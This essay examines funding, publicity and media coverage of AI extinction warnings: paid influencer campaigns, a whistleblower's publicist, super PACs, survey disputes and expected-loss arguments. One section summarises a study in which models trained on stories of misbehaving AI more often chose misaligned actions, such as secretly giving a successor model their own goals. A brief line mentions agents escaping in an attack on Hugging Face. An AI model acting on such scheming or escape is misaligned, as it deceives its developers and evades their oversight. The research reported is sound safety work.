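The Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence Statement of 2023, openly seeks a mass audience. *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* announced campaigns with "emotionally resonant" video advertisements, influencers and media placements. In June 2026 the organisation hired Rochelle Nadhiri, a former executive at Robinhood and Meta, to turn its research into "narratives that reach and move audiences" (Center for AI Safety, 2026).

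The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a gathering in Berkeley where people who usually make videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on spreading the message that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. The article also pictures creators at an event of the Frame Fellowship, a programme in this field.

These plans were public, but people who follow a channel about romance novels don't read AI safety groups' press releases. If a group pays for a video, the creator should say so in it. A creator who went to a workshop, found the argument convincing and made a video without being paid owes viewers much less explanation.

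### Who booked Coxon's interviews?

The technology publication Pirate Wires reported that Jacob Coxon had insisted he wasn't working with any third-party organisations, but "familiar sources" told it that DEY., a publicity firm for many prominent people in AI safety, was booking his interviews. One source with direct knowledge said DEY. had also booked Nate Soares in advance, for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. Pirate Wires posted this summary of its investigation on X on 24 September 2026, and SmokingJoe (2026) copied it to the conservative forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*.

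The claim about Soares matters more than the claim about Coxon's own bookings. If DEY. timed Soares's interviews to match the announcement, it knew the date beforehand, and the resignation was part of a planned campaign. Coxon's bookings don't show advance planning, because a firm can start booking interviews the morning after a client's post goes viral. A publicist would have made Coxon's media tour much easier, though producers were presumably calling him anyway. The claim about Soares comes from a single unnamed person, and Soares gives many interviews, so the overlap could be chance.

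The first press story may be another sign of planning. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* credits the Wall Street Journal with first reporting the departure. If the Journal's reporter knew about it before the posts appeared, Coxon or someone helping him had arranged the timing. But that would take only one email to the reporter, and many people who resign in protest send one.

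Whether Coxon misled anyone depends on dates and wording. His denial that he had outside help was true if he made it before DEY. began work, but false in any ordinary sense of "working with" if the firm was already booking his interviews. Pirate Wires' post doesn't give the date of the denial or the date DEY. started. It also doesn't identify who paid DEY., if anyone did, and a firm with so many clients in AI safety could have been working for one of them.

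Other outlets made Pirate Wires' evidence sound firmer than it was. *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026) uses the word "receipts", which suggests invoices or emails, but Pirate Wires' post cites only what people said. Pirate Wires' founder, Mike Solana, has long been an executive at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. That investment doesn't make the report wrong, just as DEY.'s other clients don't make Coxon wrong.

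The newsletter Obsolete dismissed the idea that publicists had made the post famous. It argued that no astroturf campaign can get more than 100 million views on X in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a much better image. This is a strong argument about the views, but it does little to rebut the narrower claim that DEY. helped turn a famous post into television interviews, through which many people who don't use X first heard of Coxon.

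### What Coxon believed before he joined

Ben Goertzel looked at Coxon's past. Goertzel leads SingularityNET, a project that is trying to build artificial general intelligence, and at first he took the story more or less at face value. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argued on 15 September that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who went into the industry with his mind made up. On this account, Coxon then chose his moment with support from a network of effective altruists. Goertzel's evidence is a series of connections:

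- In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology". It has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds.
- In 2022 he received $20,159 from a scholarship programme of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Goertzel takes this from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies charities, and calls the exact figure "online gossip" because records for individual recipients no longer seem to be public.
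- 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation, has for years advised people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.
- Coxon told TIME that he hopes to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027".

Coxon's connections to Newspeak House and 80,000 Hours prove very little. A grant to a college doesn't mean the funder recruited everyone who has held a fellowship there, and many people have read 80,000 Hours' advice without joining a coordinated effort. The scholarship is a more direct link, if he received it, but it came before his first job at an AI company. It was also almost certainly small compared with the Anthropic shares he gave up, and any account of his financial interests should include that loss.

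Goertzel has a stronger argument about where the fear came from. If Coxon already feared extinction before he trained his first large model, nothing he saw at OpenAI or Anthropic can have created the fear. Viewers who assumed that he had seen something terrifying inside the companies drew the wrong lesson from his career. Goertzel thinks the prior belief is "fine", but says Coxon didn't present himself that way. The seven posts don't describe a sudden conversion, though, so reporters and viewers may have added that part of the story. Goertzel also accepts that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt", which many people who shared his article may have overlooked.

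### Election money

The largest sums on the other side go into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It has opposed candidates who want strict rules for AI, including Alex Bores, a New York legislator who ran for Congress.

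Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported the plans of a newer group, Innovation Council Action, which has Sacks's approval. Only months earlier, Sacks had complained about a billion-dollar campaign on the other side. The same issue reported that Anthropic was setting up its own political committee, AnthroPAC, with money from employees. Transformer's own publisher is the Tarbell Center.

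| Group | Aim | Known money | Must it name its donors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Elect candidates who favour light regulation | $125 million | Yes |
| Build American AI, its nonprofit arm | Advertise for national AI rules | $10 million campaign announced in 2025 | No |
| Innovation Council Action | Support Republicans in the 2026 midterms | Over $100 million planned | No |
| Public First Action | Support AI safeguards | $20 million from Anthropic | No, but Anthropic announced it |
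| Public First's super PAC | Elect candidates who favour safeguards | $1.26 million or $2.2 million from Anthropic staff | Yes |

Public First is unrelated to the London polling firm of the same name. The two figures for Anthropic's staff come from The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026), a machine-run comparison of 13 outlets. The outlets disagreed about the sum and about whether four or five employees had given it. Super PACs report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, so readers can look up who gave and how much. Critics call nonprofits that keep their donors secret "dark money" groups because the public can't check their donors in this way.

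The sums listed for the industry's side are about ten times those from Anthropic and its staff. That ratio overstates the imbalance, because Public First has other donors and Coefficient Giving spends more than all of these groups together. But American charities cannot legally support candidates, so philanthropists' research grants don't fully offset super PACs' attack advertisements.

Much of this money isn't spent on disputing the extinction warning. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* describes 30-second advertisements in which the industry super PAC's nonprofit arm told policymakers to protect children, jobs and intellectual property with standards that let American companies win. Jobs and children were also the themes that did best when Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about the dangers of AI. A viewer could agree with the advertisements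 without learning that their sponsors oppose much of what people who fear extinction want.

### Eighty influencers and a tracking link

The best-documented hidden campaigns mostly favoured the industry. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published on 16 November 2026, found at least two dozen AI-related campaigns on X. Its reporter, Philip Dowdell, concluded that companies or groups had "likely" paid more than 80 influencers to share particular articles, including attacks on "AI doomers". He worked from the links:

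1. An influencer posts a shortened link to an article.
2. The link first takes the reader's browser to an address called mycreator.studio, with a code for the influencer and the campaign.
3. The browser moves on to the article almost instantly. In many cases the final web address includes a tag that names "urban_legend" as the source of the visit.

In its 2023 terms, the marketing company Urban Legend promises creators fees for "conversions", such as a click, a sign-up or a donation. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the company's links also used a referral link to invite followers to become paid influencers. Urban Legend declined to comment.

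Most of the posts showed no sign of being paid for, but one was labelled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, a senior policy adviser at Innovation Council Action. Schachtel founded The Dossier, the newsletter that attacked the Tarbell Center over grants that reporters disclose.

Some of the articles themselves appear to have been paid for. Trending Politics filed four of the five articles it contributed as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells editorial advertisements, ran an unsigned piece praising the sale of Nvidia chips to China, and Urban Legend created its first link to the piece within two and a half hours.

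All this is strong evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but much weaker evidence of who its clients were. Nvidia gained from posts that defended its sales, but it could have gained without paying for them. The posts also don't look like a single industry plan, because many attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke", which OpenAI's president would be unlikely to sponsor. Three of the promoted articles argued for caution about AI, so somebody may have bought warnings through the same firm.

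The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, is itself an advocacy group that campaigns to hold AI companies to their promises. OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025. But readers can check its investigation without trusting the group, because it published the underlying data and anyone can follow the links. They can't check Pirate Wires' unnamed sources in the same way.

### The reporter called Michael Chen

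The Midas Project had less evidence in an earlier case. In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, received an email from "Michael Chen", who said he was a reporter for a site called The Wire by Acutus. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that Calvin became suspicious because the email already gave the title of the unwritten article, and because Chen would only do a written interview, with loaded questions.

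Calvin could find no record of such a reporter. Tom's Hardware reported that a detection tool classed the email as AI-written and that the site's code contained a system for collecting quotes through automated interviews. The code is the stronger evidence, because detection tools make mistakes.

The connection to OpenAI is much less direct. People had shared the site's articles on X only four times, and about half of those shares came from Patrick Hynes, who runs the publicity firm Novus Public Affairs. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a group whose backers include OpenAI's president.

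Each connection may be real even if no one gave orders through it. For OpenAI to be responsible, Hynes would have to be behind the site and acting for Targeted Victory, which would have to be acting for Leading the Future, which would have to be acting for OpenAI. If each of those four steps were 80% likely given the ones before, the whole chain would be 41% likely. Landymore called the links "circumstantial" in the text of *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, but the headline leaves out that qualification. OpenAI hadn't responded by the time the article appeared.

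Goertzel's argument linking Coxon to two effective altruist funds through Newspeak House has the same weakness. Someone who accepts one of these arguments but dismisses the other is probably judging them by which side they hurt.

### From "paid" to "false"

People on both sides often go from showing that someone paid for a message to treating the message as untrue. A short calculation shows what is wrong with this. When we hear someone make a claim, we should update our odds that it is true like this:

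new odds = old odds × (chance they would say it if true ÷ chance they would say it if false)

Suppose we think a claim is 20% likely, or odds of 1 to 4. An independent expert would endorse it 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so her endorsement triples the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43%. Then we learn that a sponsor paid her and that she would have endorsed the claim whether or not it was true. We should go back to 20% but no lower, because her endorsement is not evidence for or against the claim.

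If a sponsor spends heavily to promote a claim and can find nobody to argue for it for free, however, that is some evidence against the claim. This hardly applies to the extinction warning, which Hinton and others have made without needing a fee. The case for selling chips to China also has unpaid supporters.

The calculation is also too harsh on many funded people, since most funders look for someone who already agrees with them. A grant may let a worried researcher work full time without changing her views. The money then affects how many people hear her, so it matters to anyone asking why one danger gets more attention than another.

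Organisation is an even weaker reason for disbelief. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained why the company had sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to AI safety nonprofits. He said that after Elon Musk sued OpenAI, the company found it suspicious that several groups also opposed its restructuring. The groups might have been coordinating with Musk, or they might all have disliked the same plan. One of them, Encode, had openly filed a brief in support of Musk's lawsuit. Even if the groups had coordinated, OpenAI would still have had to answer their objections.

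### When a reader should know who paid

Funding matters most when people judge a view by how many others promote it. If one client chose an article and paid eighty influencers to recommend it, their recommendations are evidence of only one judgement. The same would be true of a dozen alarming videos paid for by one AI safety group, even if their makers were sincere.

Funding also matters when readers can't check a claim or an editorial choice themselves. They can't check, for example, a columnist's impression that "everyone in Washington" is worried, or whether a reporter should have spent three months on rogue AI rather than on welfare software. A grant can therefore bias a newspaper's choice of subjects even if every article it supports is accurate.

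To be useful, a disclosure must appear with the message and name both the original donor and the intermediary. The Tarbell Center's disclosure meets the first requirement but only part of the second. The Urban Legend posts mostly met neither, which American rules often permit. Influencers must disclose payment when they advertise a product, but no comparable federal rule covers most paid posts about politics. Groups on either side could make disclosure a condition of payment.

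Coxon could have disclosed the help in one sentence, such as "a publicity firm is helping me with interviews", and few people would have minded. His report that AI staff fear extinction doesn't depend on who arranged his interviews, because three Anthropic colleagues backed it under their own names. But the public has mostly his word for his claim that senior people sound more frightened in private, so readers now have more reason to doubt it if he denied having help while DEY. was already working for him.

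## When the visibility of the warnings should be challenged

Like the questions about Jacob Coxon's publicist, many challenges to the warnings affect only part of the case.

| Speaker | Claim | Reach | Measured effect | Main challenge | Did it hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Companies should stop training the most powerful AI for six months | 31,810 signatures | Nobody paused | It cited researchers who rejected its premise | Yes, about the citation |
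| Geoffrey Hinton, from May 2023 | AI may soon surpass people and could wipe them out | News worldwide | The research institute MIRI called such statements pivotal | His 10% has no scientific basis | Yes, but his case for precautions doesn't need it |
| One-sentence Statement, May 2023 | The risk of extinction should be a global priority | Hundreds of prominent signatories | Leaders repeated it, but no policy clearly followed from it | Executives signed to promote their products | Unproven, and many signatories had nothing to sell |
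| Departing OpenAI staff, 2024 | OpenAI neglects safety and silences critics | 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's post | OpenAI promised to drop its gag terms | They gave few details | Partly, but documents confirmed the gag terms |
| "AI 2027", April 2025 | AI could surpass people at everything by the end of 2027 | Over a million readers within weeks | None measured | Its authors keep changing the date | Yes, but their short-term forecasts did well |
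| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | Superintelligence built with today's methods will kill everyone | A bestseller | None measured | They never show how | Largely |
| Amodei and Altman, autumn 2026 | AI is becoming dangerous, so companies should slow down together | News worldwide | Anthropic delayed training one model | The warnings are a sales pitch | Weak for customers, stronger for early investors |
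| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | AI staff believe it could kill everyone by 2030 | 150 million views | Lawmakers reacted, but views of AI in daily life didn't visibly change | He is no expert on extinction | Yes for the prediction, no for his report of what staff believe |

Few effects of the warnings have been measured, and some of those are only repetition. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the Statement's phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech in September 2023. That shows she had heard the warning, but not that the Commission did anything differently. Polls on the Statement have a similar weakness. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of American voters agreed with its wording in July 2023, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates a year later.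 Nobody had asked either group before the Statement came out, so we can't tell whether it persuaded anyone.

The OpenAI staff's complaint about contracts had the clearest effect, and reporters could check it against documents. The claims that spread most widely were about the future, which no document could prove or disprove.

### Anyone may dispute the claim

When people warn about a technology and ask governments to restrict it, they are making a public argument, and others need no special reason to say that it is wrong. Criticism is worthwhile even though false reassurance could lead to everyone's death. It helps people find out which precautions would work, and restrictions also cause deaths if they delay useful medicines. The high stakes are a reason for critics to be careful and to say which step of the argument they reject.

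Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. A considerable share linked the loss of control over AI to machines becoming conscious or self-aware. One paper assumed that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality.

This is a fair criticism of those papers, but the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction doesn't depend on AI being conscious. The review also excludes blogs, books and commentaries, which by its own account dominate the debate, so it can't show that the best version of the argument fails. Some of its political claims are also odd. It lists the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen among those whose ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring the extinction agenda into American policy, but Andreessen funds a political group that opposes strict rules for AI.

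### When the speaker's life is relevant

A speaker's history matters when the audience has to take the speaker's word for something, as with the invented engineer Anna Berg. Coxon's four months at Anthropic are relevant, unlike his opinion of the Democratic Party, because he was describing the company from the inside.

Scrutiny may deter the next employee who has something to report, so questions should be limited to relevant facts, but they should still be asked. A speaker's job title is relevant if knowing it would make people trust him less, because his credibility then depends on a misunderstanding.

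People who dismiss the warnings should be judged by the same standard. When Donald Trump called the danger a hoax, he was asking people to take his word for it. Jensen Huang's argument that Hinton's number is unscientific can be judged on its merits, but if he merely assured people that AI is safe, his sales of AI chips would matter a great deal. The same reasoning applies to tracing funding.

### What would justify less coverage

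Turning down a tenth interview with Coxon is ordinary editing. It takes much more to justify keeping extinction warnings out of the news because they do harm. Someone who wants this has to show that:

1. the coverage causes harm;
2. less coverage would reduce the harm;
3. the public would lose less than it gained;
4. no milder remedy would work as well.

The distraction argument is the best-known attempt to establish the first point, but experiments have given it little support so far. Critics also blame the warnings for distress and violence, and some researchers suspect that text about dangerous AI makes AI systems more dangerous.

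### Fear that people live with

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) discusses how belief in extinction from AI affects the people who hold it. It cites an October 2025 survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Of the respondents who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

Whether the warnings distress people is worth asking, but these figures don't measure it. Someone can tick "somewhat likely" without feeling anxious. A small minority may also be badly frightened, which an average would hide. To measure distress, researchers could ask the same people about anxiety and sleep before and after a wave of coverage, or show extinction headlines to some people and compare them with a control group. Hoes and Gilardi did the latter, but their published comparisons cover what people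 believed about AI, not how anxious they felt.

Even solid evidence that the warnings distress people wouldn't settle whether their visibility should be challenged. News about wars and cancer also upsets people, and newspapers print it because readers have a use for it. Distress counts most against a story that exaggerates or leaves people with nothing to do. Reporters could solve much of that problem by giving the time frame, describing the disagreement among experts and mentioning what legislators are considering.

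### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that police believe the attacker was a 20-year-old Texan, who allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

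Federal prosecutors allege that he travelled to California to kill Altman. Officials say he was carrying a document that discussed AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". By July he had pleaded not guilty to state and federal charges, including attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the document also listed the names and addresses of AI executives. His lawyer said that he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and accused the district attorney of oversimplifying the case. Police also looked into whether he had help. Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported that they were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout.

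Prosecutors have alleged a motive connected with extinction, but by July no court had tested that claim. Such a motive is compatible with psychosis, since a person in a psychotic state may fixate on an idea that is already in the news. If the document is genuine, it shows that he held the belief, but not where he got it or whether he would have attacked somebody else if he had never heard of AI risk.

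The worry about violence is still serious. A person who is certain that a handful of executives will kill everyone may conclude that violence is self-defence, and Yudkowsky and Soares's message comes much closer to certainty than Hinton's. But in the spring of the attack, 45% of American adults told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race, and almost none of them attacked anyone. Keeping the subject from all those people to avoid reaching one violent person would be far out of proportion, and it would be hard to do because anybody can read the warnings online.

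Speakers and reporters can reduce the risk in narrower ways. They can say plainly that killing an executive would be wrong and wouldn't stop AI development, keep home addresses out of stories, and avoid making attackers famous.

### Can talk of dangerous AI make AI dangerous?

Much of the text about AI in a language model's training data describes it lying, scheming or taking over. A model might learn from this that such behaviour is what people expect of an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small by current standards, and read about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Only the text about AI differed:

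- One model read ordinary web text.
- Another read the same kind of text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI.
- A third read ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems that misbehave, which made up about 1% of the total.
- The fourth read ordinary text plus a similar amount about AI systems that behave well.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with an acceptable action and a misaligned one. In one scenario, based on a passage from "AI 2027", the model designs its own successor. The model can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own.

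The invented documents described AI systems in situations similar to those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, so that they could test whether the effect carried over to them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
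| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model is the best evidence that existing text about AI does harm. But the filter removed about 9% of the web text used in the main stage of training, including general discussion of AI and text about hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000. Extinction warnings were only part of the removed text, and their share of it is unknown.

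Adding stories about misbehaving AI had a smaller effect, raising the rate by six points on scenarios that resembled the stories and not at all on the others. Companies train models further before release to make them helpful and safe. After a simple version of this training, the model trained on the extra bad examples chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model did. However, bad examples added late in training did cause a lasting increase.

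Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two written options is a crude test, and that they couldn't afford to repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary by chance. Frontier companies also use more elaborate safety training. Even so, the experiment makes it plausible that what people write about AI affects how AI behaves.

That doesn't justify less news coverage, because developers can add good examples to the training data themselves. Doing so worked far better than removing the discussion of AI, and it lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by only two to four points. The good examples often show an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it, so they discuss the danger openly. Even if newspapers stopped printing extinction warnings, decades of science fiction would still be in the training data.

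### A small chance of a vast loss

People who want the warnings to be prominent often argue from the size of the possible loss. The usual calculation is

expected loss = probability × loss

Few other news stories involve as many expected deaths as a small chance of human extinction. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.1% chance means eight million.

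The probability is the obvious weak point. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign". She describes a 2022 exercise in which 169 experts and forecasters estimated the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100. Within nearly every group, answers ranged from zero to about 75%. She argues that these numbers are baseless and that averaging them only produces another baseless number.

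A supporter can reply that the conclusion holds despite a lot of uncertainty, because even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of extinction means an expected loss of 800,000 lives. This is a good argument for investigating the danger. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI scientists, adds in its *FAQ* that it is better for the guesses of well-informed people to be public.

But the calculation can justify publicizing far too many claims. Suppose a man claims that everyone will die unless the world adopts his diet. If we give him one chance in a million of being right, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, yet no editor should put him on the front page. We need some reason to think the probability isn't far smaller than that, so we have to return to the steps of the argument.

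The calculation also measures the wrong thing for an editor, who needs to know how much difference an article would make. Say the choice is between an extinction story and one about faulty hospital software that will kill 100 patients. The hospital story has a 10% chance of getting the software fixed in time, so it saves ten lives on average. For the extinction story, the sum is

expected lives saved = 8 billion × the reduction in risk due to the article

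The article saves 80 lives on average if it lowers the risk by one part in 100 million, far more than the hospital story, but less than one life if the reduction is one part in ten billion. Nobody can tell which case applies. The article might even raise the risk, since Altman credits Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

Expected loss is therefore a good reason for a newsroom to have someone who understands the subject, but it can't show that the subject should lead the news on a particular day, or that a fiftieth article is as useful as the first.

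### What people inside the companies think

The better argument for giving the warnings attention is that the public has an interest in knowing what AI staff believe. A few companies are making decisions that could affect everyone, and their staff's beliefs help explain those decisions. This argument doesn't depend on how likely extinction is.

Reporting a belief can make it sound like a finding, but careful wording helps. Scripps News published two stories about the September warnings eight days apart. The summary of *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) said that a departing researcher reported what the people building AI "earnestly believe", and that a senior colleague agreed. The summary of *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) began by stating that AI could kill the entire human species, and only then attributed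 this to people in the industry. The first summary makes it clearer to readers that the evidence is what people in the industry believe.

Less coverage could also help companies silence their staff. American whistleblower laws do little to protect employees who go public, and OpenAI's old contracts show that a company can keep people quiet for years. Press attention gives employees some protection, because a company risks more by dismissing someone the public is watching. A newsroom that ignored anyone who mentioned extinction would also miss other things these people know. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence came in the same post as his guess of more than 10%. A reporter who read the post could have led with the admission and left the guess for later.

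### How much coverage is proportionate?

One way to judge the amount of coverage is to compare it with what AI researchers worry about. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked thousands of them in the summer of 2024 to name the one thing that worried them most. Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, compared with 10.6% about malicious use, 9.9% about misuse, 8.8% about misinformation, 7.1% about jobs and 5.1% about hype.

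In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the same team at University College London, answers the title question with "our survey suggests not". The data don't support that answer, because a researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction can still worry most about misinformation, which is already here.

In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%, or 10% in one version of the question. Critics suspected that worried people were more likely to take part. AI Impacts replied that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that researchers who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but if people who have barely considered the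 question give the same number as everyone else, respondents may be choosing a low number just because they think the outcome is unlikely and don't really know.

The two teams also disagree about whose survey is better, though both had response rates too low to assume that the respondents represent the whole field. O'Donovan's team reports a response rate of 7.6% for its London survey, while AI Impacts puts that rate at 4% and its own at 15%. The 7.6% figure counts the 7,595 people who started the London survey, out of 99,516 invited. The final analysis used 4,260 of them, or 4.3% of those invited.

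Other groups give very different answers. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* found that 59 people at a meeting in early 2026 gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A commenter pointed out that people who think advanced AI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders. A reporter can get a high or a low number by choosing whom to ask.

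AI experts don't always know the argument, either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for the argument's central idea that power helps with almost any goal. Whether the majority in such a survey is worried or calm, it includes many people who are reacting to a conclusion without knowing the main reason for it.

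Researchers may also have changed their minds since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of those questioned in the newest survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the London survey, only 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The questions are too different to measure a change, since someone can expect large benefits and still want slower progress. People can also want slower progress without expecting AI to cause human extinction.

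If we did want coverage to match researchers' main worries, we could compare existential risk's share of news articles with its share of researchers' answers. In the 27-country study of news from 2022 to 2024, 7.24% of the articles about AI's negative effects mentioned existential risk, a category that included some losses of control. In the London survey, 3.4% of answers concerned existential risk and another 4.0% concerned "alignment and control". The share in the press was about twice the share among researchers, or about the same if we count the second group. O'Donovan and colleagues write of the "prominence" of existential risk in the media. They may be right about front pages, but that prominence is hard to see in these article counts. The figures don't cover the autumn of 2026, when coverage was probably far heavier.

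It makes more sense for coverage to follow new information than to depend on how many experts are worried. Newspapers should cover a danger that only a few specialists have noticed if those specialists have good evidence. The attack on Hugging Face deserved weeks of reporting because investigators kept learning how the agents got out and who had ignored the signs. A resignation that adds a sincere opinion but no new observation deserves a prominent story about what staff believe, and then reporters should move on to the claims they can check. They could also follow the London team's advice to seek out a wider range of researchers, including those who work on AI every day and worry about other dangers.

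### Questions for a reporter

In September 2026, Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained that media coverage of the debate leaves us "uncomfortably short on answers". Reporters can't find out whether AI will kill everyone, but they can get much better answers from those who say that it will and those who say that it won't:

1. What exactly are you predicting? Semafor announced that AI pioneers had reaffirmed the "human extinction warning", but its summary quoted Paul Christiano on an irreversible "loss of control", which people might survive.
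2. By when, and under what conditions? Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years. Shendruk, who was criticising it, shortened this to 2030. Brown's summary said "within the decade", which could mean either.
3. Which parts have you seen for yourself, and which have you inferred?
4. Which step of the argument are you surest of, and which is the weakest? If you reject the warning, which step fails?
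5. Where does your number come from? Somebody who says the risk is practically zero should answer this too.
6. What could happen in the next year that would change your mind?
7. What do you stand to gain or lose, and is anyone paying for or organising your publicity?
8. What should governments or companies do now? Would you still want that if the risk were ten times smaller than you think, or ten times larger?
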